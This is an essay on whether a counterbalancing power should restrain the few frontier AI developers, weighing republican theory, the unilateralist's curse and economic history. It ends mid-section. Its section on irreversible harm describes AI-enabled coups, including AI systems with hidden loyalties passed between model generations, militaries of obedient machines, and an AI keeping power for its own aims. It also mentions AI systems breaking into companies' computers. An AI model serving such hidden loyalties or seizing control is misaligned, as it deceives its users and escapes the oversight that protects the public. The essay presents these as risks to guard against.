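# Should the Few Who Push Technology Forward Be Checked by a Counterbalancing Power?

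## The question and its terms

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Few companies can afford the work, and the people who run them make decisions that affect people well beyond their own customers. In December 2026 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told *The Economist* that history will be "stunned" by how much power three of these people hold: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI. According to the Hindustan Times, he added that individual companies can no longer "moderate this thing" and told Congress to prepare itself. He also wants government to reassert its authority over the companies, according to Business Today, and he complained of impunity among technology executives.

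The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Gates had conceded he might be a flawed messenger for this complaint, given his wealth and his years as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive. In 2000 Microsoft lost a landmark federal case over repeated abuses of its monopoly under his leadership. He objects to who makes the decisions about the technology, but he doesn't want it gone. He expects it to help cut child deaths and speed up cancer research, and he called the idea of getting rid of it altogether a "dilemma".

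His remarks contain both a diagnosis and a remedy. Someone can agree that a few executives hold too much power and still doubt that government is the right body to restrain them. Someone else can reject the diagnosis. The question, then, is whether another power should be able to restrain the few who push a technology forward, and if so, which. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, asks "who controls those who control the AI". He thinks the public argument has focused on whether humans can keep control of the machines and has neglected the old political problem of who guards the guardians.

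### What the developers decide

The field includes more than the three men Gates named. Google and Meta also build models at or near the frontier, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with them. The list is still short, and each company on it makes much the same decisions.

A developer decides how large a model to train, on what data, with which abilities, and which requests the model should refuse. It also decides when to release the model and in what form. It can keep the model for its own staff, offer it to selected customers, sell it to anyone, or publish the weights, which are the trained numbers that make the model work. Once the weights are published, anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. The developer also decides whom to serve, at what price, in which countries and for which uses. Copyright law, export controls and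 consumer protection law limit some of these decisions. Within those limits, the developer's management chooses, and most of the people affected find out afterwards.

Carvalho argues that AI companies differ from carmakers, which also choose what to build and whom to sell it to, because AI is becoming an input to other work rather than a final product, and because a company can supply it worldwide without building a factory in every market. A few leading firms could come to control "a large part of the world's cognitive labor force". In the scenario he explores, they could harm a firm they disliked by denying it access, or launch the equivalent of a national strike against a country. He presents this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, and says it depends on how hard it is for others to catch up with the leaders. As long as several companies sell comparable models, a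 refused customer can go elsewhere. That option doesn't protect people who aren't customers from the effects of training and release. If a new model makes cyberattacks easier, a hospital that never bought it can still be the target.

### Power to and power over

"Power" has two meanings, and people on opposite sides often use it differently. "Power to" is the ability to get things done, while "power over" is the ability to make others bear or obey one's decisions. Social Theory Applied's *Social Theory and the Problem of Power* (2013) quotes the psychologist Sik Hung Ng, who traces the split to rival traditions. He says theorists who see society as resting on consensus stress "power to" and its role in holding people together, while those who see conflict stress "power over" and its coercion.

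"Power over" requires another person, while "power to" does not. In practice, the same asset often creates both. A company whose model helps a laboratory design drugs has increased the laboratory's power to do its work, and once the laboratory has reorganised that work around the model, the company has also gained some power over it. Products can make customers more capable and more dependent at the same time, so the developers' admirers settle little by pointing out that the products make people more capable.

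Having power over others need not involve misusing it. From here on, "unchecked power" means power that no one else can stop, reverse or punish, whether or not its holder misuses it. It is not obvious why such power should bother anyone as long as its holder behaves well.

### Domination without interference

The best-known reason to worry about unchecked power comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which is unrelated to the American party. Its leading modern exponent, Philip Pettit (2024), defines freedom in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* as the absence of domination, which means not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other".

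Pettit reaches his view by comparing three accounts of what makes a choice unfree. For Thomas Hobbes, a person loses freedom only when something blocks the option he prefers. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that this would let a prisoner free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin's own account compares options to doors. Every door must be open, including those a person doesn't want to go through, and anyone who shuts one interferes with his freedom. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can close any door whenever he likes. Even if the doorkeeper leaves them all open, whoever walks through does so with his permission, and Pettit calls this standby control.

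The traditional example is the slave of a kindly master who never beats him and rarely gives an order. Berlin's account implies that this slave has a good deal of freedom, which most people find absurd. Pettit extends the point to an employer, "perhaps an individual, perhaps a corporate body", who can legally fire a worker at will. Even if the employer wishes he did not have this power, the worker still depends on his continued goodwill and has reason to avoid displeasing him. Pettit's rough test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

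Suppose a frontier developer has behaved well so far. It publishes its safety tests, treats customers evenly and once held back a model that worried its own staff. A chain of hospitals runs its records and scheduling on the company's system, and the company has never threatened to cut the hospitals off or change the terms without notice. By Berlin's standard the hospitals have lost no freedom, because the company hasn't interfered with them, but by Pettit's they are less free because it could do so whenever it chose.

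Domination is a matter of degree. Pettit counts an ability to interfere as domination to the extent that its holder can use it with little difficulty or danger. A long contract, a rival supplier and a court that would award damages all make interference harder or riskier for the developer, so each makes the hospitals a little freer. A statement of good intentions does much less, since the company can withdraw it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes the aim as making the master less of a master, and making him a better person does not achieve that. On this view, a thoughtful chief executive and a well-staffed safety team do not answer the complaint about domination, though they are worth having for other reasons.

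Critics going back to William Paley in 1785 have suspected that talk of domination is a roundabout way of talking about security. They say the slave of the kindly master lacks only assurance that the kindness will continue, and that if he could be certain of it, there would be nothing left to object to. Pettit replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that there is more than one way to make interference unlikely, and that a person whose safety comes from a master's exceptionally good character still has a master. This shows that the two ideas differ, but not how much the difference should weigh when restraining a developer would, say, delay a useful medicine. The same entry imagines a community where known and impartial rules govern life down to the smallest detail. Nobody there suffers domination, but hardly anyone would want to live there. So domination is a reason to restrain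 a developer, but other reasons can outweigh it.

The theory also fits some worries about AI better than others. It fits the hospitals, which depend on the developer for something they do every day. It does not fit as well for a person who has never used the model but might die in an attack that it made easier, because the developer does not control any particular choice of his. He has the simpler grievance that someone else is risking his life and he has no say in it. Both he and the hospitals can object before anything goes wrong.

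Wide discretion does not always amount to domination, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which has a great deal of latitude but is held to publicly understood goals. Philosophers disagree about what makes such power acceptable. Some require only that it be controlled by effective rules that everyone knows. Others require that the people affected control it themselves, directly or indirectly, as when a drinker gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tells him not to return it without a day's notice. An expert agency that enforced clear rules on AI developers could satisfy the first group but not the second, if it left the public with almost no say.

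### Checks, counterweights and competition

A check is a right or ability to stop or reverse a particular act. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve a new drug, which bars the company from selling it. The agency needs a legal right over that decision and courts that will uphold it, but it does not have to match the company in money or talent.

A counterweight, or counterbalancing power, is a separate power strong enough to penalize another for its acts or to bargain over them. A trade union that can shut a car factory is an example. A strike costs the company so much that its managers negotiate, even though the union has no right to veto their plans. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called this kind of power "countervailing power". A counterweight has a wider reach than a check because it can influence almost anything the other side does, but its effect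 is less certain because it depends on who can hold out longer.

Competition is different again, because it restrains only as a side effect. When two supermarkets compete for the same shoppers, each holds down the other's prices, though neither has any right over the other's decisions. This works only on things that shoppers notice and will change shops over. If both stores dump waste in the river, the rivalry does not help the family downstream and may hurt them, since a store that stops dumping takes on a cost that the other avoids. Competition can therefore protect customers from being overcharged without protecting anyone else, so the existence of several frontier developers does not by itself show that anything checks them.

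### Madison's branches

James Madison described the classic design for setting power against power in *Federalist No. 51*, his 1788 defence of the proposed American constitution. He assumes that office-holders will be ambitious and does not expect to cure them of it. He remarks that if men were angels, they would need no government. His solution is that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition."

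The sentence is often quoted without its mechanism, which has two parts. Each branch needs the constitutional means to resist the others, such as the president's veto over bills. Its members also need a personal motive to use those means, which Madison supplies by tying "the interest of the man" to the rights of his office. A senator who cares only about his own standing will still defend the Senate, because his standing depends on it. Both parts are necessary, because officials without the means can only complain, and officials without a motive are unlikely to use the powers they have.

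A counterbalancing power must also be independent. Teaching American History's *Federalist No. 51* explains that members of one branch should not, with some specific exceptions, appoint the members of another or set their salaries. In the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Federalist 51* (2023), Madison writes that if judges depended on the legislature for their pay, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". Anyone who proposes that AI companies pay the outside auditors who inspect them has to answer this objection.

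### The balance of power among states

A balance of power exists when no holder of power can dominate all the others. States have often kept one another from dominating, although they have no constitution over them. David Hume, in his essay "Of the Balance of Power" (1752), argued that the ancients practised this long before anyone used the phrase. Athens backed Thebes against Sparta until Thebes won a crushing victory at Leuctra, then switched to Sparta's side. Hiero of Syracuse was an ally of Rome, but he sent help to Carthage when its mercenaries revolted because he did not want to face a Rome that had no rival. Hume considered this ordinary prudence, since a state that did not help the weaker side would later face the stronger one alone.

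Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), tried to explain why balances of power keep recurring even when no statesman intends them. His theory assumes only that there is no authority above the states and that the states want to survive. Since no one will rescue it, each state has to watch the strongest and respond by building up its own economy and army or by finding allies. Unlike Madison's balance, the one Waltz describes doesn't need a designer.

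Such a balance protects the independence of the main players, but it can harm others. Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a rough balance among themselves in the late eighteenth century by dividing up Poland.

### What changes with companies

Neither model fits AI development well. Rival developers have the ambition Madison relied on, but no constitution gives one of them the right to halt another's training run or block a release. An ambitious rival's natural response to a dangerous new AI system is to build a better one.

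Waltz's reasoning runs into the opposite difficulty, because companies have a government above them that can tax, fine or break them up and can jail their directors. A weaker developer that feels threatened can go to court or lobby for a new law, so it has less need to balance for itself. Some forms of balancing may also be illegal. If several companies agreed to hold back the market leader, competition authorities might well treat the agreement as an illegal cartel. The wish to survive is also weaker than among states, which seldom sell themselves to a neighbour. A company's owners will often sell to a larger rival if the price is good, and the balance then loses a member.

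The biggest difference is therefore that companies have a government above them that can restrain them, while states do not. But this brings back the problem of the guardian, since a state strong enough to protect citizens from a powerful company is also strong enough to dominate them itself. In his earlier entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Republicanism* (2003), Pettit calls the state a two-edged sword and lists the traditional precautions, including divided powers, limited terms of office and citizens who keep watch. A company can also capture a regulator or a rule, turning it to its own advantage.

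There is also no single government above all the developers. American companies answer to the US government and Chinese companies to the Chinese government, and Waltz's description applies more or less as he wrote it to relations between the two governments. If a developer ever grew strong enough to defy its own government, as Carvalho fears some might, the description would start to apply within that country as well.

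### The possible answers

- No special counterweight. Ordinary law and competition are enough, and ambitious developers should otherwise be free to build.
- Government. Public authorities should be able to inspect, delay or forbid what developers do, as Gates wants and as some developers have themselves requested.
- Rivals. Other developers, or other states, should be strong enough that none can dominate.
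- Wide access. The technology and the ability to modify it should spread until no small group controls it, a position that Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has defended in an essay.
- A single holder. Some technology is too dangerous to spread or to race for, and one closely guarded project should have it.
- An organised public. Workers, users and voters should be able to withhold their labour, their custom or their consent.

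## The argument for a counterbalancing power

The case for a counterbalancing power rests on five premises:

1. A few actors decide how the technology advances.
2. Their aims or their judgement may differ from those of the people affected.
3. The harm could be vast and irreversible.
4. Nothing now in place would reliably stop them.
5. A counterweight would prevent more harm than it causes.

If all five hold, some other power should be able to restrain the developers, though the argument leaves open which one. Anyone who accepts Pettit's account of domination can reach that conclusion without all five, since Pettit objects to unchecked power even when it harms nobody. The full argument is for readers who want to know what harm unchecked power would do.

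### A few actors decide

The premise of the argument is that a handful of companies decide for everyone else how frontier AI is trained and released. It doesn't require those companies to be as powerful as states, and by ordinary measures none comes close. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income and that over two billion people live in electoral democracies.

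80,000 Hours thinks AI companies' share of power could grow. The companies already use some models without releasing them, and they may withhold more if models become more dangerous. Only the owners and a few favoured customers could then use the best systems. A company that automated AI research might also get far ahead of its rivals, though people disagree about whether its lead would keep growing.

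80,000 Hours concedes that power may also stay spread out without intervention. AI might prove less capable than its builders hope, or automated research might bring only a small boost that rivals soon match. If progress depended less on expensive training runs, more companies could afford to compete at the frontier, and their competition would give ordinary customers access to strong models.

Those possibilities count against the forecast that a few people will run everything. They weaken the premise much less, because a few people already control training and release, and even twenty frontier developers would be a tiny fraction of the people affected.

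### Their aims or judgement may differ

The simplest reason to expect a difference is money. In *Big Tech downplaying grave AI risks for profit, warns Bill Gates*, Weise reports Gates as saying that people in the industry are very worried in private but tell one another to keep quiet for the sake of the next trillion dollars they hope to raise. Some of that silence has since ended. In September, NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026) noted that the chief executives were giving increasingly loud warnings while they continued building. These warnings don't change the incentive. A company that stops while its rivals continue may lose customers and investors, but if it continues, the public bears much of the risk.

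Good motives wouldn't solve the problem either. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that people who care only about the common good will still act too often if each of them can act alone. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose five developers could each release a model that would do more harm than good. Each studies the question honestly and independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release would be beneficial. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9^5, or 59%. In the other 41% of cases, at least one developer gets it wrong, and one release is enough to cause the harm. For N developers with an error rate of p, the chance that at least one releases the model is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a 10% error rate, that is 10% for one developer, 27% for three and 65% for ten.

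The most optimistic member of the group decides for everyone. The average of many honest estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the highest tends to be too high, and it rises as the group grows. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each actor estimates the value of an act with a random error that is equally likely to be upwards or downwards. If the act is moderately bad, with a true value one standard deviation of that error below zero, a lone actor goes ahead about 16% of the time, and at least one of four actors does so about half the time.

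Their clearest historical case is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it, and only one of them had to think it was a good idea. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two in 1859 for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If three of the five developers must agree before anyone releases the model, the chance of a harmful release falls from 41% to 0.9%, because at least three of them would have to make the same mistake. Requiring unanimity would cut it to one in 100,000. But if each developer also has a 10% chance of misjudging a good act as harmful, unanimity would block 41% of good acts, because one mistaken objector is enough to stop everyone. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

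All of these figures assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful for AI companies. Developers hire from the same universities, read the same papers and hope for the same profits, so they may well make the same mistakes. If all five made identical errors, a harmful model would have a 10% chance of release whether one, three or all five had to agree. This would weaken the curse, since the risk when any one developer can act alone would fall from 41% to 10%, but it would also remove the benefit of requiring three to agree, which had cut the risk to 0.9%. If the five shared one judgement half the time and judged separately the other half, the risk would be about 25% when one developer can act alone and 5% when three must agree.

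In that situation, an outsider helps more than another developer would. If an independent reviewer with its own 10% error rate can veto releases by five identical developers, the chance of a harmful release drops from 10% to 1%. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that the people able to undertake a project are disproportionately those who thought it worth pursuing, since the doubters never acquired the means. A vote among frontier developers would therefore leave out everyone who declined to start an AI company because it looked too dangerous.

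Developers could in principle correct for the curse themselves. An actor who knows that others face the same choice can consider what it would mean to be the only one in favour, and demand stronger evidence before going ahead. In one worked example with a typical error of 1, a lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero, but each of two actors should wait for an estimate of 0.54, and each of four for an estimate of 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise rejects the idea that the curse afflicts every agent. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do the calculation. Even if developers could, they could still reverse their decision to be cautious.

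A harder objection is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most others with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes their concession as support for the mavericks. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies deferred so much to authority that the curse may have brought them closer to the right amount of independence, and that scientists today no longer need this correction.

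Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that mavericks are safe when something filters out their harmful mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because it will go through a long series of tests before it reaches patients. Markets likewise depend on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people consider worthless, and most of the failures do little harm to anyone else. Armstrong thinks the curse does most damage where no such filter exists, which he expects with very rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He thinks future AI fits all three categories. His view supports restraint at the frontier of technology but doesn't imply that everyone should conform.

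The unilateralist's curse also complicates the complaint that too few people decide. Every extra developer who can act alone raises the risk, so on this consideration alone, one careful holder is safer than wide access. Lowering the risk requires giving more people a say over each act while letting fewer carry it out alone.

### Who gained from earlier machines

Developers and the public can also disagree about what a technology is for and who should profit from it. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make the historical case for a counterbalancing power. They say that before modern times, ordinary people shared in the gains only when landowning and religious elites were too weak to take the whole surplus (quoted in an economic historian's hostile review for the Cato Institute).

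Acemoglu and Johnson's main example is the Industrial Revolution. The early machines did not raise workers' incomes for almost a hundred years, according to *Live Long and Prosper* (Loungani, 2023), a review of their book. Cotton became one of the largest industries in Britain, yet the real wages of cotton weavers did not rise for decades, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). City Journal reports that they give unions much of the credit for the later rise in wages. They similarly argue that in the decades after the Second World War, strong unions, regulation and fairly enlightened managers ensured that automation came with plenty of new skilled jobs, according to Publishers Weekly's *Power and Progress*.

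Acemoglu and Johnson accept that automation can raise wages when it brings new tasks that make workers more productive, or when related industries hire more people. But they think wages are unlikely to rise if workers cannot push for their share.

The economist Paul Seabright, writing in the TLS (2023), disputes some of this history. Peasants' real wages in Western Europe rose substantially after the Black Death, although elites would have preferred to hold them down. Wages fell again more than a century later because the population grew, not because feudalism returned. The peasants gained without being organised, because there were fewer of them and landowners needed their labour. Seabright adds that a technology can spread power by itself, as spears and bows did by giving the weak a better chance against the strong than clubs had.

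The Cato Institute's reviewer credits private enterprise, rather than the state, with making people about 3,000% better off than they were two centuries ago, after inflation. A profitable invention attracts imitators, who drive down the price until most of the benefit reaches customers. On this account, even the workers who lost at first eventually gained enormously.

Seabright's examples show that "only" is too strong, because workers can gain from scarcity as well as from organisation. But they are less reassuring about AI. If the peasants prospered because labour was scarce, software that replaces labour would take that advantage away. The Cato reviewer's long run was also long enough that a weaver could have spent his entire working life waiting for the general improvement to reach him.

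The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR) in Washington criticizes Acemoglu and Johnson for not going far enough. It argues that the wealthy also rely on political power to secure the gains from technology, and gives the example of enclosure, which increased English landlords' control over the land and displaced the peasantry. If so, the political power of the wealthy, and not only the market, shapes the distribution of those gains when no one intervenes to change it.

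### The harm could be vast and irreversible

Unlike a fall in wages, some harms from AI may be permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Irreversibility matters more to the argument than size, because nobody can learn from an irreversible mistake and do better next time. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on keeping AI aligned with human welfare, puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade above 10%, according to Dnes.bg's *И Бил Гейтс се притесни от ИИ*. That is his personal judgement, and nobody knows how to measure such a probability.

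People could cause irreversible harm by using obedient machines to take power, even if no machine ever escapes control. Every ruler so far has depended on other people. A tyrant needs soldiers who will fire, officials who will collect taxes and workers who will produce something to tax. These people can refuse, desert or work slowly, and a ruler falls if enough of them do. Large projects also depend on many people. As 80,000 Hours notes, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Their leaders have to persuade or pay all these people, and any of them might object or talk to a journalist.

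AI that could do the work of soldiers, clerks and engineers would remove a government's dependence on people for that work. It would also weaken the government's selfish reason to look after its citizens, which is that healthy and contented people work harder, pay more tax and rebel less. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, the government would have more reason to please them.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three ways AI could help a person or small group seize political control without legitimate authority (a power grab).

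- AI loyal to one leader. A head of government could order military systems that obey him personally rather than the law. A human army contains people who might refuse an unlawful order, and an army of such machines would not.
- Hidden loyalties. A system could appear to serve its users while secretly serving someone else, much as a spy does. 80,000 Hours adds that, since AI helps to build later AI, the loyalty could pass from one generation of systems to the next until it reached the army.
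- Exclusive access. A few people could have the use of systems far better at strategy, persuasion or hacking than anything available to those who might resist them.

A coup of this kind would not need a large force. 80,000 Hours cites cases in which a few battalions took a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. It also observes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. But if that is because too many people would refuse to take part, the record would be a poor guide to what happens once machines that never refuse can replace them.

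Such a regime might also be very hard to remove. Strikes and uprisings work because rulers need labour and fear crowds, and a ruler with automated factories and an automated army would have less reason to worry about either. Even the dictator's death might not end the regime, because AI could go on enforcing the dead leader's wishes. The Khmer Rouge killed a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and 80,000 Hours uses the case to show what a small group can do when nobody can stop it.

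A reader who replied to *AI-enabled coups* thought that the plotters might lose control of the AI they used. They would have to trust it to take power for them and could not easily use people to supervise it, so an AI with its own aims could keep the power. This makes an attempted coup more dangerous for everyone, but it may also make one less likely, since an ambitious person who doubts that the AI will obey him has a reason not to try.

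Still, concentrated power does not by itself prove that catastrophe will follow. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that such a claim needs separate evidence for the first failure, its spread, the collapse of the safeguards and the loss of any way to recover. They are writing about delegation to AI, where people who hand over important decisions may keep the right to overrule them, the means to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The same applies to power held by a company. If a route to disaster has five steps, and each has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole route has about a 3% chance.

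80,000 Hours also concedes to sceptics that whoever seizes one government still does not rule the world. It accepts that a ruler with nothing to fear might have less reason to torture dissidents, and that AI could produce so much wealth that people without a vote would live better than today's rich.

But those comforts would depend on the ruler's goodwill, which leaves everyone in the position of Pettit's slave with the kindly master. The premise is also only that the harm could be vast, and even a 3% chance of permanent tyranny would justify considerable precautions. Sienicki and Sienicki's objection does suggest that restraints should target steps that can't be reversed, such as secret control of military AI, before a developer's size or wealth as such.

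### Nothing in place would reliably stop them

This premise depends on the word "reliably", and how reliable a safeguard must be depends on whether the harm can be undone. Catching nine dangerous products in ten would be good enough for toasters, but not for products that could do irreversible harm. Victims can sue developers, investors can leave and prosecutors can bring charges, but these restraints mostly take effect after the damage. A court cannot collect more than a company and its insurers can pay, and no payment can undo the release of a model whose weights are public.

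To prevent harm, someone has to understand the technology and have the authority to intervene in time. Gates told NPR that the US government's understanding of AI is weak. The government funded the development of rockets and nuclear weapons, so it had many experts who could see how quickly those fields were moving. AI developed largely outside government, and he described the federal government as "playing catch-up". That same week, President Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart, high-IQ president". Such a president might well stop a reckless developer, but only while he was in office and willing to use his power.

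An interview with one critic, Gates, cannot replace a survey of the law. The developers' own conduct is better evidence. Dnes.bg reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Dario Amodei's call for the leading laboratories to slow down together. They would have had little reason to do so if they thought existing rules already kept the pace safe. Their support is welcome, but it doesn't oblige anyone to slow down.

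Armstrong offers grounds for optimism about institutions. Countries have learned to handle shared problems such as pollution through long, tedious negotiations, and powerful states accept the results, at least grudgingly. He doubts, for example, that a single city would start cooling the planet over everyone else's objections, although most cities could afford to. 80,000 Hours adds that voters, journalists and officials all stand to lose power if a small group takes control, and will fight hard to keep it if they can tell what is happening.

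Both points have limits, as the people who make them recognise. Governments in the 1920s were not equipped to catch pollution, so nobody stopped lead from going into petrol, with disastrous results. Armstrong also warns that a large technology company can put a product in front of a huge number of people at once, and that legislators are unlikely to take it away if it proves popular. Much of what matters happens inside the companies, so voters and journalists may hear of a problem only after the damage is done, as when AI systems broke into other companies' computers in 2026. Institutions may well adapt eventually, but the premise requires only that they might do so too late.

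### A counterweight would prevent more harm than it causes

Someone can accept everything so far and still oppose a counterweight, because the people who restrain others also make mistakes. The example of the five developers roughly illustrates the tradeoff between preventing harmful acts and blocking good ones. Suppose that of every 100 acts they consider, 95 would do good and five would do harm, and that everyone independently misjudges 10% of each kind. The last column of the table shows how much damage a harmful act must do, as a multiple of the benefit from a good one, for the rule to work better than leaving every developer free.

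| Who must approve an act | Harmful acts that go ahead | Good acts blocked | Damage at which the rule pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 41% | almost none | (the comparison) |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.4 times the benefit |
| Any one developer, plus an outside reviewer | 4% | 10% | 5 times |
| All five | almost none | 41% | 19 times |

Requiring three of the five to agree is worthwhile even if a harmful act does less than half as much damage as a good act does good, but requiring unanimity is worthwhile only if the damage is at least nineteen times the good. Unanimity would be an absurd requirement for a new photo-editing program, but an engineered pandemic would easily do that much damage. Nobody knows the real error rates, and shared errors would undermine the three-of-five rule, as they did before. The figures also leave out the harm caused by delay, such as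 the deaths of patients waiting for a useful medicine to be approved.

A deeper problem is that the counterbalancing power could itself be abused. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power but might make it easier for officials to do so. A second Cato Institute review makes the related complaint that Acemoglu and Johnson define power so broadly that it includes both a government's orders and a salesman's persuasion. The two call for different precautions because people can ignore a salesman but may go to prison for ignoring the government.

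Campaigns against power grabs could also backfire. Detailed public warnings might give ambitious people ideas, and anyone who believes a rival is about to seize control has a reason to move first. Seabright's more mundane worry is that newspapers are full of demands to rein in technology billionaires, but no two editorialists agree on how to do it. He adds that the effects of a technology are much easier to diagnose afterwards than to predict.

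Some restraints carry less of this danger than others. 80,000 Hours favours measures that a power-seeker would struggle to exploit, such as audits of AI systems for hidden loyalties and rules that make companies disclose what their systems can do. It also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers. An official who learns that a model secretly serves someone can expose it without gaining control of it. The power to seize the model and run it himself would be much more tempting. The premise is therefore easiest to defend for counterweights that can stop or reveal an act without gaining the means to commit it.

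At least one precedent is encouraging. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. The pause lasted only months and needed no new government agency. But the scientists belonged to one profession, mostly in one country, and none was seeking investment on the scale of a trillion dollars.

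## The argument for leaving ambitious developers free

Opponents of a counterweight mostly dispute the last two premises. They say that law and competition already restrain developers well enough, and that further restraint would do more harm than good because most of what it blocked would have been useful. Both claims rest on the view that progress comes from a few unusually driven people trying things that almost everyone else considers foolish, and that the rest of the population gets most of the benefit.

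### The entrepreneur and his prize

The best-known account of such people comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). His entrepreneur builds a business on an untried possibility, such as a railway or a new kind of sausage, and doesn't have to invent anything. This is hard because it lies outside everyone's routine and because other people resist. Banks refuse to lend, customers refuse to buy, and sometimes a mob attacks him. Schumpeter thought only a small fraction of the population had the aptitude for it.

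Entrepreneurs drive what Schumpeter called "creative destruction", in which new products and methods keep ruining the firms that depended on the old ones. He thought economists were wrong to focus on price competition between neighbouring shops, when the real danger to all of them was the department store. Even a firm with no current rival may behave well because it fears that one will appear.

Few people would pay to develop a new product if competitors could copy it immediately. Innovators need some protection, such as a patent, a secret process or a head start, and the monopoly profit they make while it lasts is their prize. Schumpeter compared this protection to the brakes on a car, which allow people to drive faster. A few prizes are much larger than they need to be, and these attract many people who will never win one. In the prosperous 1920s, about half of American corporations lost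 money, broke even or earned too little to justify the effort.

His most striking case is the Aluminum Company of America, which most economists called a monopoly. Between 1890 and 1929, the price of its basic product fell by 88% and its output rose from 30 tonnes to 103,400. On this view, a frontier developer's lead and high profits are no cause for alarm, because the profits fund expensive experiments that may fail, and a newcomer will eventually take both the lead and the profits away.

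Schumpeter himself drew the more modest conclusion that his argument counted only against breaking up large firms indiscriminately, not against state regulation, though he doubted that every agency could be trusted to regulate sensibly. He also expected the heroic entrepreneur to become obsolete as teams of trained specialists made innovation routine.

AI companies fit both of Schumpeter's descriptions of innovation. According to City Journal, Altman persuaded Musk to finance OpenAI and then raised enough money for its researchers to work for years before they released a public product. That is what Schumpeter's entrepreneur does. But OpenAI found that its systems improved predictably with more data and computing power, and spending more on a predictable process is closer to the routine innovation Schumpeter foresaw. The case for indulging rare personalities is therefore stronger when they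 are founding a company than when they are running an established one.

### What an overseer cannot know

Economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argued that no central authority could run an economy well, because the knowledge it would need is scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is standing idle. Such facts change constantly and are lost when officials combine them into statistics. Hayek therefore thought decisions should be left to the "man on the spot", who learns what he needs to know about the rest of the world from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of people use less of it without knowing why.

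That essay is about making good use of existing resources. Hayek extended the argument to discovery in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*. Nobody would hold a race if they knew in advance who would win, and people likewise need competition because they don't know which ideas will work. An overseer who chose between lines of research beforehand would need knowledge that only the research could supply.

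The history of AI supports him here. City Journal recounts that through the 1980s most researchers hoped to build intelligence by writing out explicit symbols and rules. A small group led by Geoffrey Hinton kept working on neural networks, which learn from data, although few companies were interested. Today's frontier models are neural networks, so an expert board that backed only the majority's approach in 1985 would have passed over the one that led to them.

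But forbidding a particular danger requires less knowledge than choosing a direction for research. A fire inspector can close a nightclub with blocked exits even if he doesn't know how to run one. Hayek's argument still has some force against the inspector, who can't see what good the closed business would have done. But Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, and whether a model can help someone make a virus is a scientific question.

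Hayek's argument is also hard to use in defense of a handful of giant companies. He wanted many separate people to make the plans, and he described monopoly as a halfway house to central planning "which few like when they see it." A developer in San Francisco that sets the terms on which hospitals on every continent use its model is far from the local circumstances that Hayek wanted decision-makers to know.

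### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen turned these ideas into a creed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He has a financial stake as well as convictions, because his venture capital firm invests in technology companies. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations are shrinking in developed countries and resources are limited, he concludes that technology is the only lasting source of growth. He thinks markets are the best way to find better technology, because people close to the customer have the useful knowledge and sellers who disappoint customers must improve or close.

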